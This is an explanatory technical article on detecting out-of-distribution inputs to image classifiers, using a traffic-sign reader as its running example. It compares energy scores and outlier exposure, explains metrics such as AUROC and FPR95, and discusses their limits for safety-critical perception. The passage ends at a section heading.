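# Energy scores and outlier exposure for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, and their limits in safety-critical perception

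## What an out-of-distribution detector does and how it is scored

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on. Most such models cannot abstain. A traffic-sign classifier names a sign for every picture, even a pizza advertisement, and a car acting on that answer may brake in the middle of a fast road. A detector adds a score for how unfamiliar the input looks, so that the car can disregard the classifier when the score is too high. Two widely used methods are the energy score, which is computed from the raw outputs of a trained network, and outlier exposure, which adds stand-in "unknown" images to the training data so that the network becomes less confident on anything unfamiliar.

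Researchers disagree about whether energy scores or outlier exposure are reliable enough to check a perception network's output before it reaches a car's brakes or an aircraft's controls, once the weather or surroundings change. Much of that disagreement is about which inputs count as out-of-distribution and which of several similar-looking metrics a paper reports.

### Why a classifier always has an answer

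Take a car sold in Europe. Its software cuts each roadside sign out of the camera image and passes the crop to a classifier with four classes: stop, give way, 30 limit and 50 limit. The last layer of the network produces one raw number per class, the logit. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. It raises e to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

probability of class i = exp(logit i) / sum of exp(logit j) over all classes j

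Suppose a classifier produces logits of 9, 3, 1 and 1 for a clear photograph of a stop sign. Softmax converts these to a 99.7% probability of "stop". Now suppose the image shows a round red advertisement for a pizza shop instead, and the logits are 4, 1, 0 and 0. All four are lower than before, but softmax still gives "stop" a probability of 92%.

Two properties of the formula produce this. First, the probabilities must add up to 1 over the four known classes, which leaves no share for "none of these". Second, only the differences between logits matter, so logits of 9, 6, 5 and 5 would give exactly the same 92%. The overall level of the logits, which might have been a warning, does not affect the result, though the energy score keeps it. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) traces the wider problem to the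 closed-set assumption, the habit of building classifiers as if every future input will come from the same distribution as the training data.

The oldest common way to detect unfamiliar inputs is to use softmax confidence, the probability a classifier assigns to its top class. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) first showed that this number is misleading when read as a real probability. Given random noise, a classifier of handwritten digits had an average confidence of 91%. But the paper also found that confidence tends to be lower on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, even when both are high. A detector can therefore use confidence to rank inputs without treating it as a real probability.

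Using confidence as the score worked surprisingly well. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, had an average confidence of 72% on pictures of unrelated scenes, which is high enough to suggest recognition. Yet it was less confident on a random scene than on a random CIFAR-10 picture about 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. For the digit classifier, tested against letters in various typefaces, the figure was 85%. The method needs no retraining and takes almost no extra computation, and it has become a baseline for later detectors. Hendrycks and Gimpel also used the score to predict errors on familiar images, which is a separate task from detecting unfamiliar ones.

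### What counts as unfamiliar

An in-distribution (ID) input comes from the same distribution as the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different one. Suppose the car's training data are daylight photographs of the four signs in clear weather. An input can then be OOD in at least two ways. A semantic shift changes the content, as when the camera photographs a horse-crossing sign and none of the four classes is correct. A covariate shift changes the appearance but not the correct label, as when the camera photographs a stop sign in fog or through a scratched lens.

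*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a covariate shift as a change in p(x), the distribution of inputs, that leaves p(y|x), the link from input to label, unchanged. It also describes a concept shift, where p(x) stays the same but the labelling changes. For example, a country might keep its road signs but give one of them a new meaning. No score computed from the image could detect that change, since the images are the same as before.

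Whether a detector should flag the foggy stop sign depends on what the detector is for. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for comparing detectors, counts covariate-shifted images as ID because their labels are still among the known classes. On this view, an ideal system reads the foggy sign correctly and raises no alarm. Hodge and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, list unexpected fog among the shifts that a monitor ought to notice, because the evidence for the system's safety no longer covers it. Rejecting the foggy sign is therefore a false alarm on the first view and a correct detection on the second.

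Zhang and colleagues also noticed that OOD had no formal definition, and they proposed one. Roughly, a distribution is OOD relative to another when nearly all of its probability lies in a region where the other has essentially none. This is stricter than everyday usage. Photographs taken at dusk would probably not qualify, because they overlap with photographs from the late afternoon. The horse-crossing sign would qualify, because that image with that label never occurs in the training distribution.

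Benchmarks further divide OOD inputs into near and far. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of the benchmark, uses "near" for test sets with only a semantic shift and "far" for those that add an obvious change of style. For the car, the horse-crossing sign is near, and a crop of tree bark is far. The terms have a different meaning for ImageNet, a large photograph collection with a thousand classes. Zhang and colleagues found its content too varied to sort this way, so they grouped the test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. The claim that detectors struggle with near-OOD images is therefore partly true by construction on ImageNet, although it is a finding on CIFAR-10.

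Engineers also define a boundary by roads and weather instead of data. The British standards body BSI's vocabulary entry *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) defines the ODD as the operating conditions a driving system is specifically designed for, including limits of geography and time of day. The concept now has some role in regulation. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving in June 2026. Under the March draft, manufacturers would have to describe geographic limits, road types, weather, lighting and surrounding traffic, according to the law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

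It is tempting to treat "outside the ODD" and "OOD" as the same thing. They come apart in both directions. Say the car's ODD is European roads in daylight without thick fog:

| What the camera crops out | Shift from the training data | Inside the ODD? |
|---|---|---|
| Stop sign on a sunny day in France | None | Yes |
| Stop sign through a scratched lens | Covariate | Yes |
| Stop sign in thick fog | Covariate | No |
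| Horse-crossing sign in France | Semantic, near | Yes |
| Tree bark, cropped by mistake | Semantic and covariate, far | Yes |
| Stop sign on a sunny day in Ohio | Almost none | No |

The last row shows a problem with using an image detector to enforce an ODD: the car is on the wrong continent, but the image crop looks ordinary. Hodge and colleagues stress the opposite case, in which a rare sign belongs to the ODD but appears in too few training images for the network to learn it.

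### From a score to an action

A monitor runs beside the network and accepts or rejects its input or output. It becomes a gate when the system acts on its decision. The detector computes a suspicion score for the input, such as 1 minus softmax confidence, and compares it with a threshold that the engineers set in advance. In a car that reads traffic signs, for example, the car uses the reading if the score is below the threshold. Otherwise, it discards the reading and falls back to something safer.

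The fallback depends on the system. The sign reader might keep to the lower of the last two speed limits. If the vehicle is no longer in the driving conditions it was designed for, then under guidance from the University of York it should hand control to a human driver or bring itself to a minimum risk condition. But a car that keeps slowing down for signs it could have read is annoying, and on a motorway it may be dangerous.

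In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) call the threshold a safety-critical design choice. They criticize benchmarks for mostly avoiding that choice, since the threshold can differ between test sets. A deployed car has to use the same threshold for all inputs.

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' own experiment shows how much this hides. They tested ODIN, a refinement of softmax confidence proposed by Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. ODIN divides the logits by a constant before softmax and slightly changes the pixels to raise confidence, which tends to raise it more for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. With a threshold that kept 95% of CIFAR-10 test images, ODIN wrongly accepted 4.3% of images from a small version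 of ImageNet, 11.4% of scene photographs, and 50.9% of cropped house numbers. When they instead tuned the threshold on a separate set of unfamiliar images, the miss rate on house numbers fell to 17.0%, but the detector rejected 19.6% of familiar images. The network was the same throughout. A miss rate applies to a detector and a particular kind of unfamiliar input, and the car's engineers can't control which kind it will encounter.

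### The numbers that papers report

Imagine that the suspicion scores of ID inputs follow a normal curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. OOD inputs follow one with mean 2 and standard deviation 2. The wider spread is plausible, since some unknown objects look like nothing on any road and others look a great deal like a stop sign. Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for the other:

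| Threshold | ID inputs rejected | OOD inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| −1.29 | 90% | 5% |
| 0 | 50% | 16% |
| 1 | 16% | 31% |
| 1.64 | 5% | 43% |

The most common summary is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of OOD inputs caught against the share of ID inputs rejected, over every threshold. The area is the chance that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious score than a random ID input. Here the OOD score minus the ID score has mean 2 and standard deviation √(1² + 2²), about 2.24, and the chance that it is above zero is about 81%.

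Hendrycks and Gimpel offered a rough scale, which they called debatable, that rates an AUROC of 80% to 90% as "good". The table shows how a detector in that range performs, and most people would not want the performance in any of its rows in a car.

AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how rare OOD inputs are. Recall is the share of OOD inputs the detector catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, tested with one OOD input for every five ID inputs. At that ratio, with the threshold at 1.64, about 70% of the example detector's alarms would be correct. If one input in a thousand were OOD, about 1% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

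An AUPR therefore means little unless the reader knows the proportions of in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs in the test set, and which of the two was treated as the positive class, the one to be found. For example, Hendrycks and Gimpel tested a network that tags parts of speech in newspaper text against weblogs. With newspaper text as the positive class, the AUPR was 88%, compared with 86% for random scores.

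The third common metric is FPR95, the false positive rate at 95% true positive rate. Unlike AUROC, it depends on which class is treated as positive, and papers differ on this. Liang and colleagues treat ID inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Hendrycks and colleagues treat OOD inputs as positive, so theirs is the share of ID inputs rejected when the threshold catches 95% of OOD inputs. Plainer names for the two are the *miss rate at 95% ID kept* and the *false-alarm rate at 95% OOD caught*, respectively.

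"FPR95" can refer to either of two error rates. One is the share of OOD inputs the detector misses when it keeps 95% of ID inputs, which is 43% for the example detector (bottom row of the table). The other is the share of ID inputs it wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD inputs, which is 90% (top row).

While building a ship classifier, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues noticed that papers cite one another but switch between counting ID and OOD inputs as positive without making this explicit (*Robust Uncertainty Estimation for Classification of Maritime Objects*, 2023). Humblot-Renaux and colleagues made the same complaint that year, and listed the first *OpenOOD* among the papers that count ID as positive. Version 1.5 counts OOD as positive, but *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) still defines the metric with ID as positive. *In or Out?*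 (2023) probably has the clearest wording. It describes a detector that accepts or rejects inputs, and counts the OOD inputs that the detector falsely accepts.

Neither number can be calculated from the other or from AUROC. If the standard deviations in the example are swapped, so that ID scores have a standard deviation of 2 and OOD scores have a standard deviation of 1, AUROC stays at 81%, but the miss rate becomes 90% and the false-alarm rate becomes 43%.

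### Which figure for which decision

A safety engineer who wants to claim that the gate stops unfamiliar signs needs the miss rate. The car must accept most ordinary signs or nobody will use it, so the engineer sets the threshold to meet that requirement and then measures how many unknown signs still get through. The example detector misses 43% of them, so the car cannot rely on the gate alone. The miss rate is also practical because the engineer can set the threshold using only ID data, which they already have, though measuring the misses still takes a sample of unknown signs.

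The false-alarm rate shows whether a strict gate would be practical for the car. Suppose the hazard analysis concludes that the gate must catch 95% of unknown signs. If the false-alarm rate at that setting is 90%, the car would discard nine out of ten ordinary signs and spend nearly all its time in fallback. The engineer would then have to find a better detector or a fallback that can serve as the normal way of driving. With this measure, even the threshold depends on the sample of unknown signs, so it may be wrong for the ones the car meets on the road.

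The 95% in both figures is a research convention, not based on a safety argument. A camera classifies many crops a minute, so a gate that rejects 5% of ordinary ones would raise frequent false alarms. An engineer would want to know the miss rate when the gate rejects a much smaller share of ordinary crops, which cannot be lower and is usually higher.

Hodge and colleagues sensibly advise writing detector requirements as measurable targets, of the form "a false positive rate of X% at a true positive rate of Y%". Such a requirement is ambiguous unless it also states whether in-distribution or out-of-distribution inputs are the positive class. If the limit is a 50% false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, the example detector passes with 43% under one definition and fails with 90% under the other.

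## The energy score on a trained image classifier

The pizza advertisement's logits of 4, 1, 0 and 0 give the same softmax confidence as logits of 9, 6, 5 and 5, but the energy score is about −4.1 for the first set and −9.1 for the second. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score as a replacement for softmax confidence in trained classifiers. Computing it takes one line of arithmetic on the logits and does not change the classifier's predictions.

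### From the softmax denominator to the energy

The overall level of the logits is lost when softmax divides by the total of the exponentials. The energy score keeps that total and takes minus its logarithm:

E(x) = −log( sum of exp(logit j) over all classes j )

When one logit is well above the rest, the total is almost exactly e to the power of that logit, so the energy is almost exactly minus that logit. A clear image of a stop sign with a top logit of 9 has an energy of about −9. The detector treats inputs with higher energy as more likely to be out-of-distribution.

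The name comes from energy-based models, which borrow from statistical physics the idea that likely states have low energy. Liu and colleagues define the energy of pairing an image with a class as minus the logit of that class. Combining the classes as above gives what physicists call the free energy. The full formula has a temperature, which divides the logits before the sum and multiplies the result. Raising the temperature from 1 towards 1,000 made the detector worse, so they left it at 1, and the score has no parameter to tune.

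Softmax confidence and energy are closely related. Confidence is e to the power of the largest logit, divided by the total, so its logarithm is:

log(confidence) = largest logit − log(total) = largest logit + E(x)

Here is the calculation for a classifier with three classes:

| Logits | Total of the exponentials | Softmax confidence | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 2, 1 | 2,991.1 | 0.997 | −8.003 |
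| 3, −3, −4 | 20.2 | 0.997 | −3.003 |

In both rows the energy plus the largest logit is about −0.003, which is the log of the confidence. Liu and colleagues argue that this addition makes softmax confidence a poor detector. Familiar images tend to have a high top logit and a low energy, so adding the two cancels most of the difference between familiar and unfamiliar images. In their example from a real CIFAR-10 classifier, a CIFAR-10 picture and a picture of a house number had confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but energies of −11.19 and −7.11.

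### The test without retraining

Benchmark results are stronger evidence than one well-chosen pair of pictures. Liu and colleagues trained WideResNet, a standard convolutional classifier, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on six sets of unfamiliar images: one of textures, one of cropped house numbers (SVHN), and four of scene photographs. They repeated the test with CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. Each cell below gives the result for softmax confidence and then for energy. Miss rates are measured at the threshold that keeps 95% of in-distribution images.

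| Unfamiliar images | CIFAR-10 miss rate | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-100 miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 59.28% → 52.79% | 88.50% → 85.22% | 83.29% → 79.41% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 48.49% → 35.59% | 91.89% → 90.96% | 84.59% → 85.82% |
| Places365 scenes | 59.48% → 40.14% | 88.20% → 89.89% | 82.84% → 80.56% |
| LSUN scenes, cropped | 30.80% → 8.26% | 95.65% → 98.35% | 66.54% → 35.32% |
| LSUN scenes, resized | 52.15% → 27.58% | 91.37% → 94.24% | 82.42% → 79.47% |
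| iSUN scenes | 56.03% → 33.68% | 89.83% → 92.62% | 82.80% → 81.04% |
| Average | 51.04% → 33.01% | 90.90% → 91.88% | 80.41% → 73.60% |

The average CIFAR-10 miss rate fell from 51.04% to 33.01%, a large gain for a change that requires no retraining. But AUROC rose by only one point on average, and it fell on the texture and house-number datasets even though the miss rate improved on both.

These results are compatible because AUROC also depends on the other thresholds. On textures, energy does better than softmax confidence at the threshold that keeps 95% of CIFAR-10 pictures. It must do worse at some stricter thresholds, since the range from 95% to 100% is too narrow to explain a three-point fall in AUROC. Perhaps some textures produce larger logits than most CIFAR-10 pictures do. An engineer who needed a strict threshold for rejecting textures might well prefer softmax confidence.

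On CIFAR-100, the average miss rate fell from 80.41% to 73.60%, but about three quarters of that improvement comes from the cropped LSUN scenes. Without them, the average falls only from 83.2% to 81.3%, so a gate using either score would accept about four in five unfamiliar images and wouldn't be much use.

Energy was also not clearly the best detector in the paper. On CIFAR-10, its miss rate was slightly lower than those of ODIN (35.71%) and the Mahalanobis score (37.08%), which measures how far an image's internal features lie from the average features of each class. But the Mahalanobis score had a higher AUROC than energy on CIFAR-10 (93.27%), and its miss rate on CIFAR-100 was only 54.04%. However, it needs tuning, sometimes with extra data. The best argument for plain energy is that it needs neither and usually beats softmax confidence. Liu and colleagues got far lower miss rates on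 CIFAR-10 by fine-tuning the network on stand-in outliers, which is a different method with different risks.

### Does energy follow the density of the data?

Liu and colleagues also make the theoretical claim that energy scores are "provably aligned with the density of inputs". An image's density is roughly how concentrated the training distribution is around it. If the claim were true, it would matter more for safety than any row in the table, because it would give engineers a reason to trust the detector on unfamiliar images that nobody has tested.

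The idea behind the claim goes back to Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. They define the joint density of an image and a class as the exponential of the logit, divided by an unknown constant Z that makes everything add up to one. Summing over the classes gives a density for the image alone:

log p(x) = −E(x) − log Z

So the energy is minus the log density, up to a constant. However, p(x) is the density of a model defined from the logits, and the algebra doesn't make that model match the distribution that the training images came from. *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022) gives a similar derivation in an appendix, where the energies are also introduced by definition.

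Any match would have to come from training. Classifiers normally learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the log of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. Adding 5 to each of the logits 3, −3 and −4 gives 8, 2 and 1. If the first class is correct, the loss is about 0.003 in both cases, but the energy differs by 5. As *Stabilized training of joint energy-based models and their practical applications* (2023) points out, the amount added can differ for every image without changing the class probabilities.

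For example, suppose two sign readers give identical probabilities for every image, but the second adds 5 to all four logits whenever the image is dark. They make the same predictions and have the same loss, but the second gives every dark image a much lower energy, so a detector using it would treat night scenes as especially familiar. Because the loss alone doesn't determine the energy, it can't ensure that the energy reflects the density.

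Grathwohl and colleagues knew about this freedom and used it. They add a second training objective that raises the model's density on training images and lowers it on images the model generates, which makes training slower and less stable. Liu and colleagues count avoiding this objective as an advantage of their method. That is fair from an engineering point of view, but the objective would also have supported the density claim.

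The argument for the energy score is based on gradients. Each training step raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others. The energy is close to the negative of the top logit, and on training images the top class is usually the correct one, so training lowers their energy. This seems right, but it doesn't cover images outside the training set. A network that learns to give large logits to red octagons may also give fairly large logits to a round red advertisement, and the argument provides no upper bound on those logits.

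### Why energy may work anyway

The same gradients suggest a better explanation. For each image, the loss pushes the correct logit up by 1 minus its probability and every other logit down by its own probability, so the pushes add up to zero. Ordinary gradient descent therefore doesn't change the sum of the last layer's weights over the classes. Weight decay, a common addition that shrinks all weights a little at each step, pulls that sum towards zero. The average logit should then stay close to zero for every image, familiar or not. Ordinary training is therefore unlikely to produce a network that adds 5 to all logits for dark images, although such a network is possible.

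If the logits average to zero, the energy equals the average log probability over the classes. The log probability of every class is its logit plus the energy, so the logits cancel when we average over the classes.

Suppose the sign reader assigns two images the same softmax confidence, 99.9% for "stop". In the first, the other three classes share the remaining 0.1% equally, and the energy is −6.0. In the second, nearly all of the 0.1% goes to "give way" and the two speed limits get one in a million each, which makes the energy −8.6. A real stop sign might look slightly like a give-way sign and nothing like a speed limit, while an unfamiliar object might look slightly like every class. If so, the tiny probabilities help distinguish real signs from unfamiliar objects, and energy is sensitive to them.

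This explanation doesn't involve density. It also implies that the energy depends on the starting weights, the optimiser and the amount of weight decay. In the ImageNet tests in *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026), the energy score's AUROC ranged from 92% on one convolutional network to 71% on a vision transformer, where softmax confidence reached 80%. Those networks differ in architecture as well as training, so the results only weakly support the explanation. They are still a good reason to retest the detector whenever someone retrains or replaces the classifier.

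### Is density the right target?

There is some evidence that a better match to density wouldn't help. Liu and colleagues compared their plain classifier with the model of Grathwohl and colleagues, which uses the same formula but trains it to behave as a density. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the AUROCs were:

| Unfamiliar images | Formula trained as a density | Energy of a plain classifier |
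|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 67% | 91% |
| CIFAR-100 | 67% | 87% |
| Faces (CelebA) | 75% | 78% |

The two networks differ in other ways, so the comparison isn't controlled. Still, the result is the opposite of what one would expect if energy worked by approximating density.

Other density models do badly too. Grathwohl and colleagues tested Glow, a generative model that can calculate the density it assigns to an image. When trained on CIFAR-10, Glow had an AUROC of 5% on house numbers, meaning it almost always assigned a higher density to the house number than to the CIFAR-10 picture. For a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich, *Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2021), Elflein trained energy-based models as density estimators and found that on most datasets they did not inherently outperform the alternatives.

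Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, give a reason why even a perfect density might disappoint. They prove that the true density ranks images in exactly the same order as an ideal classifier that separates training images from uniform random noise. Telling road signs from television static is easy, and skill at it says little about telling road signs from advertisements. (They also show that after energy fine-tuning, the ideal energy depends on which outliers the engineers chose.)

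Yixuan Li, who co-wrote the 2020 energy paper, later took a more careful position on density. Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *Your Classifier Can Be Secretly a Likelihood-Based OOD Detector*, describe existing scores for classifiers as either heuristic or dependent on strong assumptions. Their version scales every image's features to length one. It assumes that the features of each class cluster around a mean direction, with the same spread for every class, and that all classes are equally common. Under those assumptions, the log of the sum of exponentials, after scaling by a fixed temperature, equals the log density of the features, not the images, plus a constant. Training still optimizes only for correct class probabilities, so the features may not fit the assumptions.

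### Inputs far from the training data

A theorem about softmax confidence partly motivated the energy score. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) studies networks built with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. These networks divide the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input.

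Multiplying all of an input's values by a larger and larger factor eventually moves it into a region that it never leaves. From then on, each logit rises or falls at a constant rate as the factor grows. Unless two classes have exactly the same weights in that region, one logit's lead over the others keeps growing for almost every starting input. Softmax confidence therefore approaches 100% on inputs that are nothing like the training data.

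*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proved a related result for inputs in which only one feature grows, such as a single measurement in a patient's record. The result also covers ensembles, which combine several networks, and three further measures of uncertainty, including entropy. In each case the uncertainty settles at a fixed value, though ideally it would keep rising as the input gets stranger. The proof assumes that every logit responds at least slightly to the growing feature. In experiments on synthetic data, certainty was constant over wide areas, as expected, except along some decision boundaries and in an ensemble whose training encouraged its members to differ.

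Ulmer and Cinà did not analyse energy, which doesn't settle at a fixed value because the logits go to plus or minus infinity. Energy can fall as an input moves away from the data, when it should rise. Say three logits start at zero and change by 2, 1 and −3 with each step away from the data. After one step, confidence is 73% and energy is −2.3. After ten steps, confidence is above 99.99% and energy is −20, so the detector classifies the input as extremely familiar.

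With rates of −1, −2 and −3, confidence would also approach 100%, but energy would rise, so the detector would catch an input that softmax confidence misses. But if the average logit stays at zero for all inputs, the rates must add up to zero, so at least one is positive and the energy falls without limit. A constant average logit probably makes energy useful near the training data, but it would guarantee that the detector misses inputs far enough away.

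How much this matters for a camera is debatable. Hein and colleagues say the theorem doesn't directly apply to images because pixels have a maximum value, although the same technique can in principle produce images that the classifier labels with high confidence. The results are more worrying for inputs without a natural limit, such as some sensor readings. They do show that more unusual inputs don't always get more suspicious scores.

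### FEVER-OOD and the blind spots of the last layer

An unfamiliar image can also get a low energy without being extreme. A classifier's last layer turns features, the numbers that summarise an image inside the network, into logits. *FEVER-OOD* (Isaac-Medina, Che et al., 2025) pointed out that this layer ignores most of the ways features can differ.

Their CIFAR-10 network has 128 features and 10 classes. Ten logits can respond to at most 10 independent directions in feature space, so at least 118 independent directions have no effect on any logit. These directions make up the layer's null space. If a feature responded strongly to pictures of food, but the last layer of the sign reader gave it a weight of zero for all four signs, its response to the pizza on the advertisement would not affect the energy. Softmax confidence has the same limitation because it uses the same logits. Detectors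 that use the features directly can avoid it.

Other directions affect the logits, but only slightly. The smallest singular value of the weight matrix measures the weakest of these effects. If it is 0.01, moving the features a distance of 10 in the weakest direction moves the logits a distance of only 0.1, so the energy hardly changes.

Isaac-Medina and colleagues propose two main fixes, both of which require training. The first is a linear layer that compresses the features before they reach the last layer, which gives the last layer a smaller null space. The second is a loss penalty that grows as the smallest singular value shrinks. They tested these on networks whose training already uses artificial outliers, so their figures aren't comparable with those for plain energy.

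| CIFAR-10 network | Average miss rate at 95% ID kept | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No repair | 33.66% | 94.83% |
| Penalty only | 33.19% | 94.66% |
| Compression to 96 features, with penalty | 28.22% | 94.74% |
| Compression to 10 features, no penalty | 37.61% | 91.95% |

The improvement to 28.22% is the best result from several settings. Each figure is an average over five runs, and results varied widely between runs. For the unrepaired network, the miss rate on house numbers alone had a standard deviation of more than 10 percentage points.

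It is also unclear whether the compression works for the stated reason. Two linear layers in a row are equivalent to one, so the path from 128 features to 10 logits still ignores at least 118 directions. The compression only means that an earlier layer discards some of them. Compressing to 10 features can remove the last layer's null space completely, yet this gave a worse detector and a worse classifier. The gain at 96 features probably comes from how the extra layer changes training.

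The penalty can also make detection worse. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, adding it alone raised the miss rate from 39.33% to about 65%. Isaac-Medina and colleagues suggest that the penalty disturbed the already trained last layer. Adding both the penalty and a new compression layer lowered the miss rate to 36.50%.

### TriScore and the offsets between classes

Gursoy and Mansard look for a fix that works on a frozen classifier. They observe that some classes get larger logits than others on average, even when the evidence in the image is no stronger. The raw energy therefore depends on these class differences as well as on the evidence in the particular image.

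One correction is to average each class's logit over at most 5,000 familiar images and subtract those averages before calculating the energy. Suppose the average logit is 2 for "stop" and −2 for "50 limit". One image has a top logit of 6 for "stop", another has a top logit of 4 for "50 limit", and all other logits are far lower. The raw energies are about −6 and −4, so the first image looks more familiar. After the correction they are about −4 and −6, so the second does.

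The correction doesn't resolve the problem with density, because it subtracts the same numbers for every image. A network that added 5 to every logit for dark images would still give those images an energy 5 lower. The correction also didn't improve detection by itself. Averaged over four ImageNet classifiers, the corrected energy had an AUROC of 81.27%, against 81.82% for the standard version. Gursoy and Mansard acknowledge this and treat the correction as a component to combine with other signals.

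TriScore adds two of these signals. One estimates how small a change in the internal features would erase the top class's lead over the next-highest-scoring classes. The other checks whether the class probabilities stay stable when the image is flipped or slightly cropped. The method uses only familiar images to put all three signals on a common scale, then gives more weight to whichever signal is most unusual for a given image.

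The main test used adversarial images, which are ordinary pictures altered slightly to make the classifier fail. TriScore had the highest average AUROC of the 16 detectors on all four classifiers, but only 62% to 72%. When set to catch 95% of the altered images, it also rejected 71% to 89% of the ordinary ones. On unaltered unfamiliar images, seven of the 15 other detectors had a higher average AUROC than TriScore.

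TriScore also needs three forward and three backward passes per image through the network or its last layers, while plain energy needs one forward pass. The attacks in the main test targeted only the classifier, and Gursoy and Mansard report that TriScore is not robust against an attacker who knows about the detector and targets it too.

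## Training on stand-in outliers

An ordinary classifier's training set contains no unrelated images, such as pizza advertisements, so the classifier doesn't learn how to respond to them. For outlier exposure, Hendrycks and colleagues add a large collection of miscellaneous images to the training set and an extra term to the loss. This term pushes the network towards giving every class equal probability on those images.

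### The outlier exposure loss

For a classifier with K classes, the loss has two terms:

loss = average over training images of −log(probability of the correct class)
+ λ × average over auxiliary outliers of −(1/K) × (sum of log(probability of class j) over all K classes)

The first term is the usual cross-entropy. The second is the cross-entropy between the network's output and a uniform distribution, and it is smallest when all K probabilities are equal. The number λ sets the weight of the second term, and Hendrycks and colleagues used 0.5 for images.

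If the pizza advertisement is one of the auxiliary outliers for the four-class sign reader, its logits of 4, 1, 0 and 0 give a loss of 2.83, while four equal logits would give the minimum of 1.39. A training step lowers the logit for "stop" in proportion to 0.92 − 0.25, the gap between its probability and an equal share, and raises the other three logits by the same total. After enough steps, each sign has a probability of about 25% for the advertisement, and this low softmax confidence identifies it as an outlier.

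These pushes add up to zero, as they do in ordinary training, so the average logit should again stay close to zero. In that case the second term equals minus the energy, so outlier exposure raises the energy of the outliers too. "Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure" never mentions energy, but it tested the average log probability as a score in place of softmax confidence two years before the energy paper. On the same fine-tuned networks, this change cut the false-alarm rate, measured with 95% of OOD inputs caught, from 38.5% to 33.3% for CIFAR-100 and from 28.2% to 19.6% for Places365, a set of scene photographs.

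### How well it worked

For the small-image experiments, Hendrycks and colleagues took auxiliary images from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures scraped from the web. Both CIFAR datasets were drawn from that collection, so the team removed the CIFAR pictures first. For larger images, they used the roughly 22,000 classes of ImageNet-22K, minus the thousand in the standard ImageNet.

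For the CIFAR experiments, they trained a network normally for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), then fine-tuned a copy with the outliers for ten more. They chose λ using noise and corrupted training images, such as pictures cut into 16 squares and shuffled, and never tuned it on a test set. The table gives results for softmax confidence before and after fine-tuning, averaged over eight or nine kinds of unfamiliar image.

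| Training images | Auxiliary outliers | False-alarm rate at 95% OOD caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 80 Million Tiny Images | 6.3% → 0.1% | 98.0% → 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 34.9% → 9.5% | 89.3% → 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80 Million Tiny Images | 62.7% → 38.5% | 73.1% → 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet (200 classes) | ImageNet-22K | 66.3% → 14.0% | 64.9% → 92.2% |
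| Places365 | ImageNet-22K | 63.5% → 28.2% | 66.5% → 90.6% |

These are big improvements for a short fine-tuning run, and the classifier's error rate on CIFAR-10 rose only from 5.16% to 5.27%. Training with the outliers from the start worked even better, with a classification error of 4.26% and a false-alarm rate of 6.15%, but it takes longer.

The averages flatter the method somewhat, because three of the eight test sets for each CIFAR network consist of computer-generated patterns. Here are the false-alarm rates for each set:

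| Unfamiliar images | CIFAR-10 network | CIFAR-100 network |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 14.4% → 0.7% | 54.3% → 12.1% |
| Noise with only two pixel values | 47.6% → 0.5% | 39.0% → 17.1% |
| Generated blobs | 16.2% → 0.6% | 58.0% → 12.1% |
| Textures | 42.8% → 12.2% | 71.5% → 54.4% |
| House numbers | 28.8% → 4.8% | 69.3% → 42.9% |
| Places365 scenes | 47.5% → 17.3% | 70.4% → 49.8% |
| LSUN scenes | 38.7% → 12.1% | 74.0% → 57.5% |
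| The other CIFAR dataset | 43.5% → 28.0% | 64.9% → 62.1% |

Without the three generated sets, the average false-alarm rate still falls from 40% to 15% on CIFAR-10, but only from 70% to 53% on CIFAR-100. At 53%, a gate would reject about half of the ordinary images to catch 95% of the unfamiliar photographs.

The last row is the near-OOD test, like the horse-crossing sign for the sign reader. The CIFAR-100 network gains less than three points on it. Places365 had a similar test, with photographs of 69 kinds of scene outside its 365 classes. The false-alarm rate was 87.3% before outlier exposure and 87.5% after.

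### Which outliers worked

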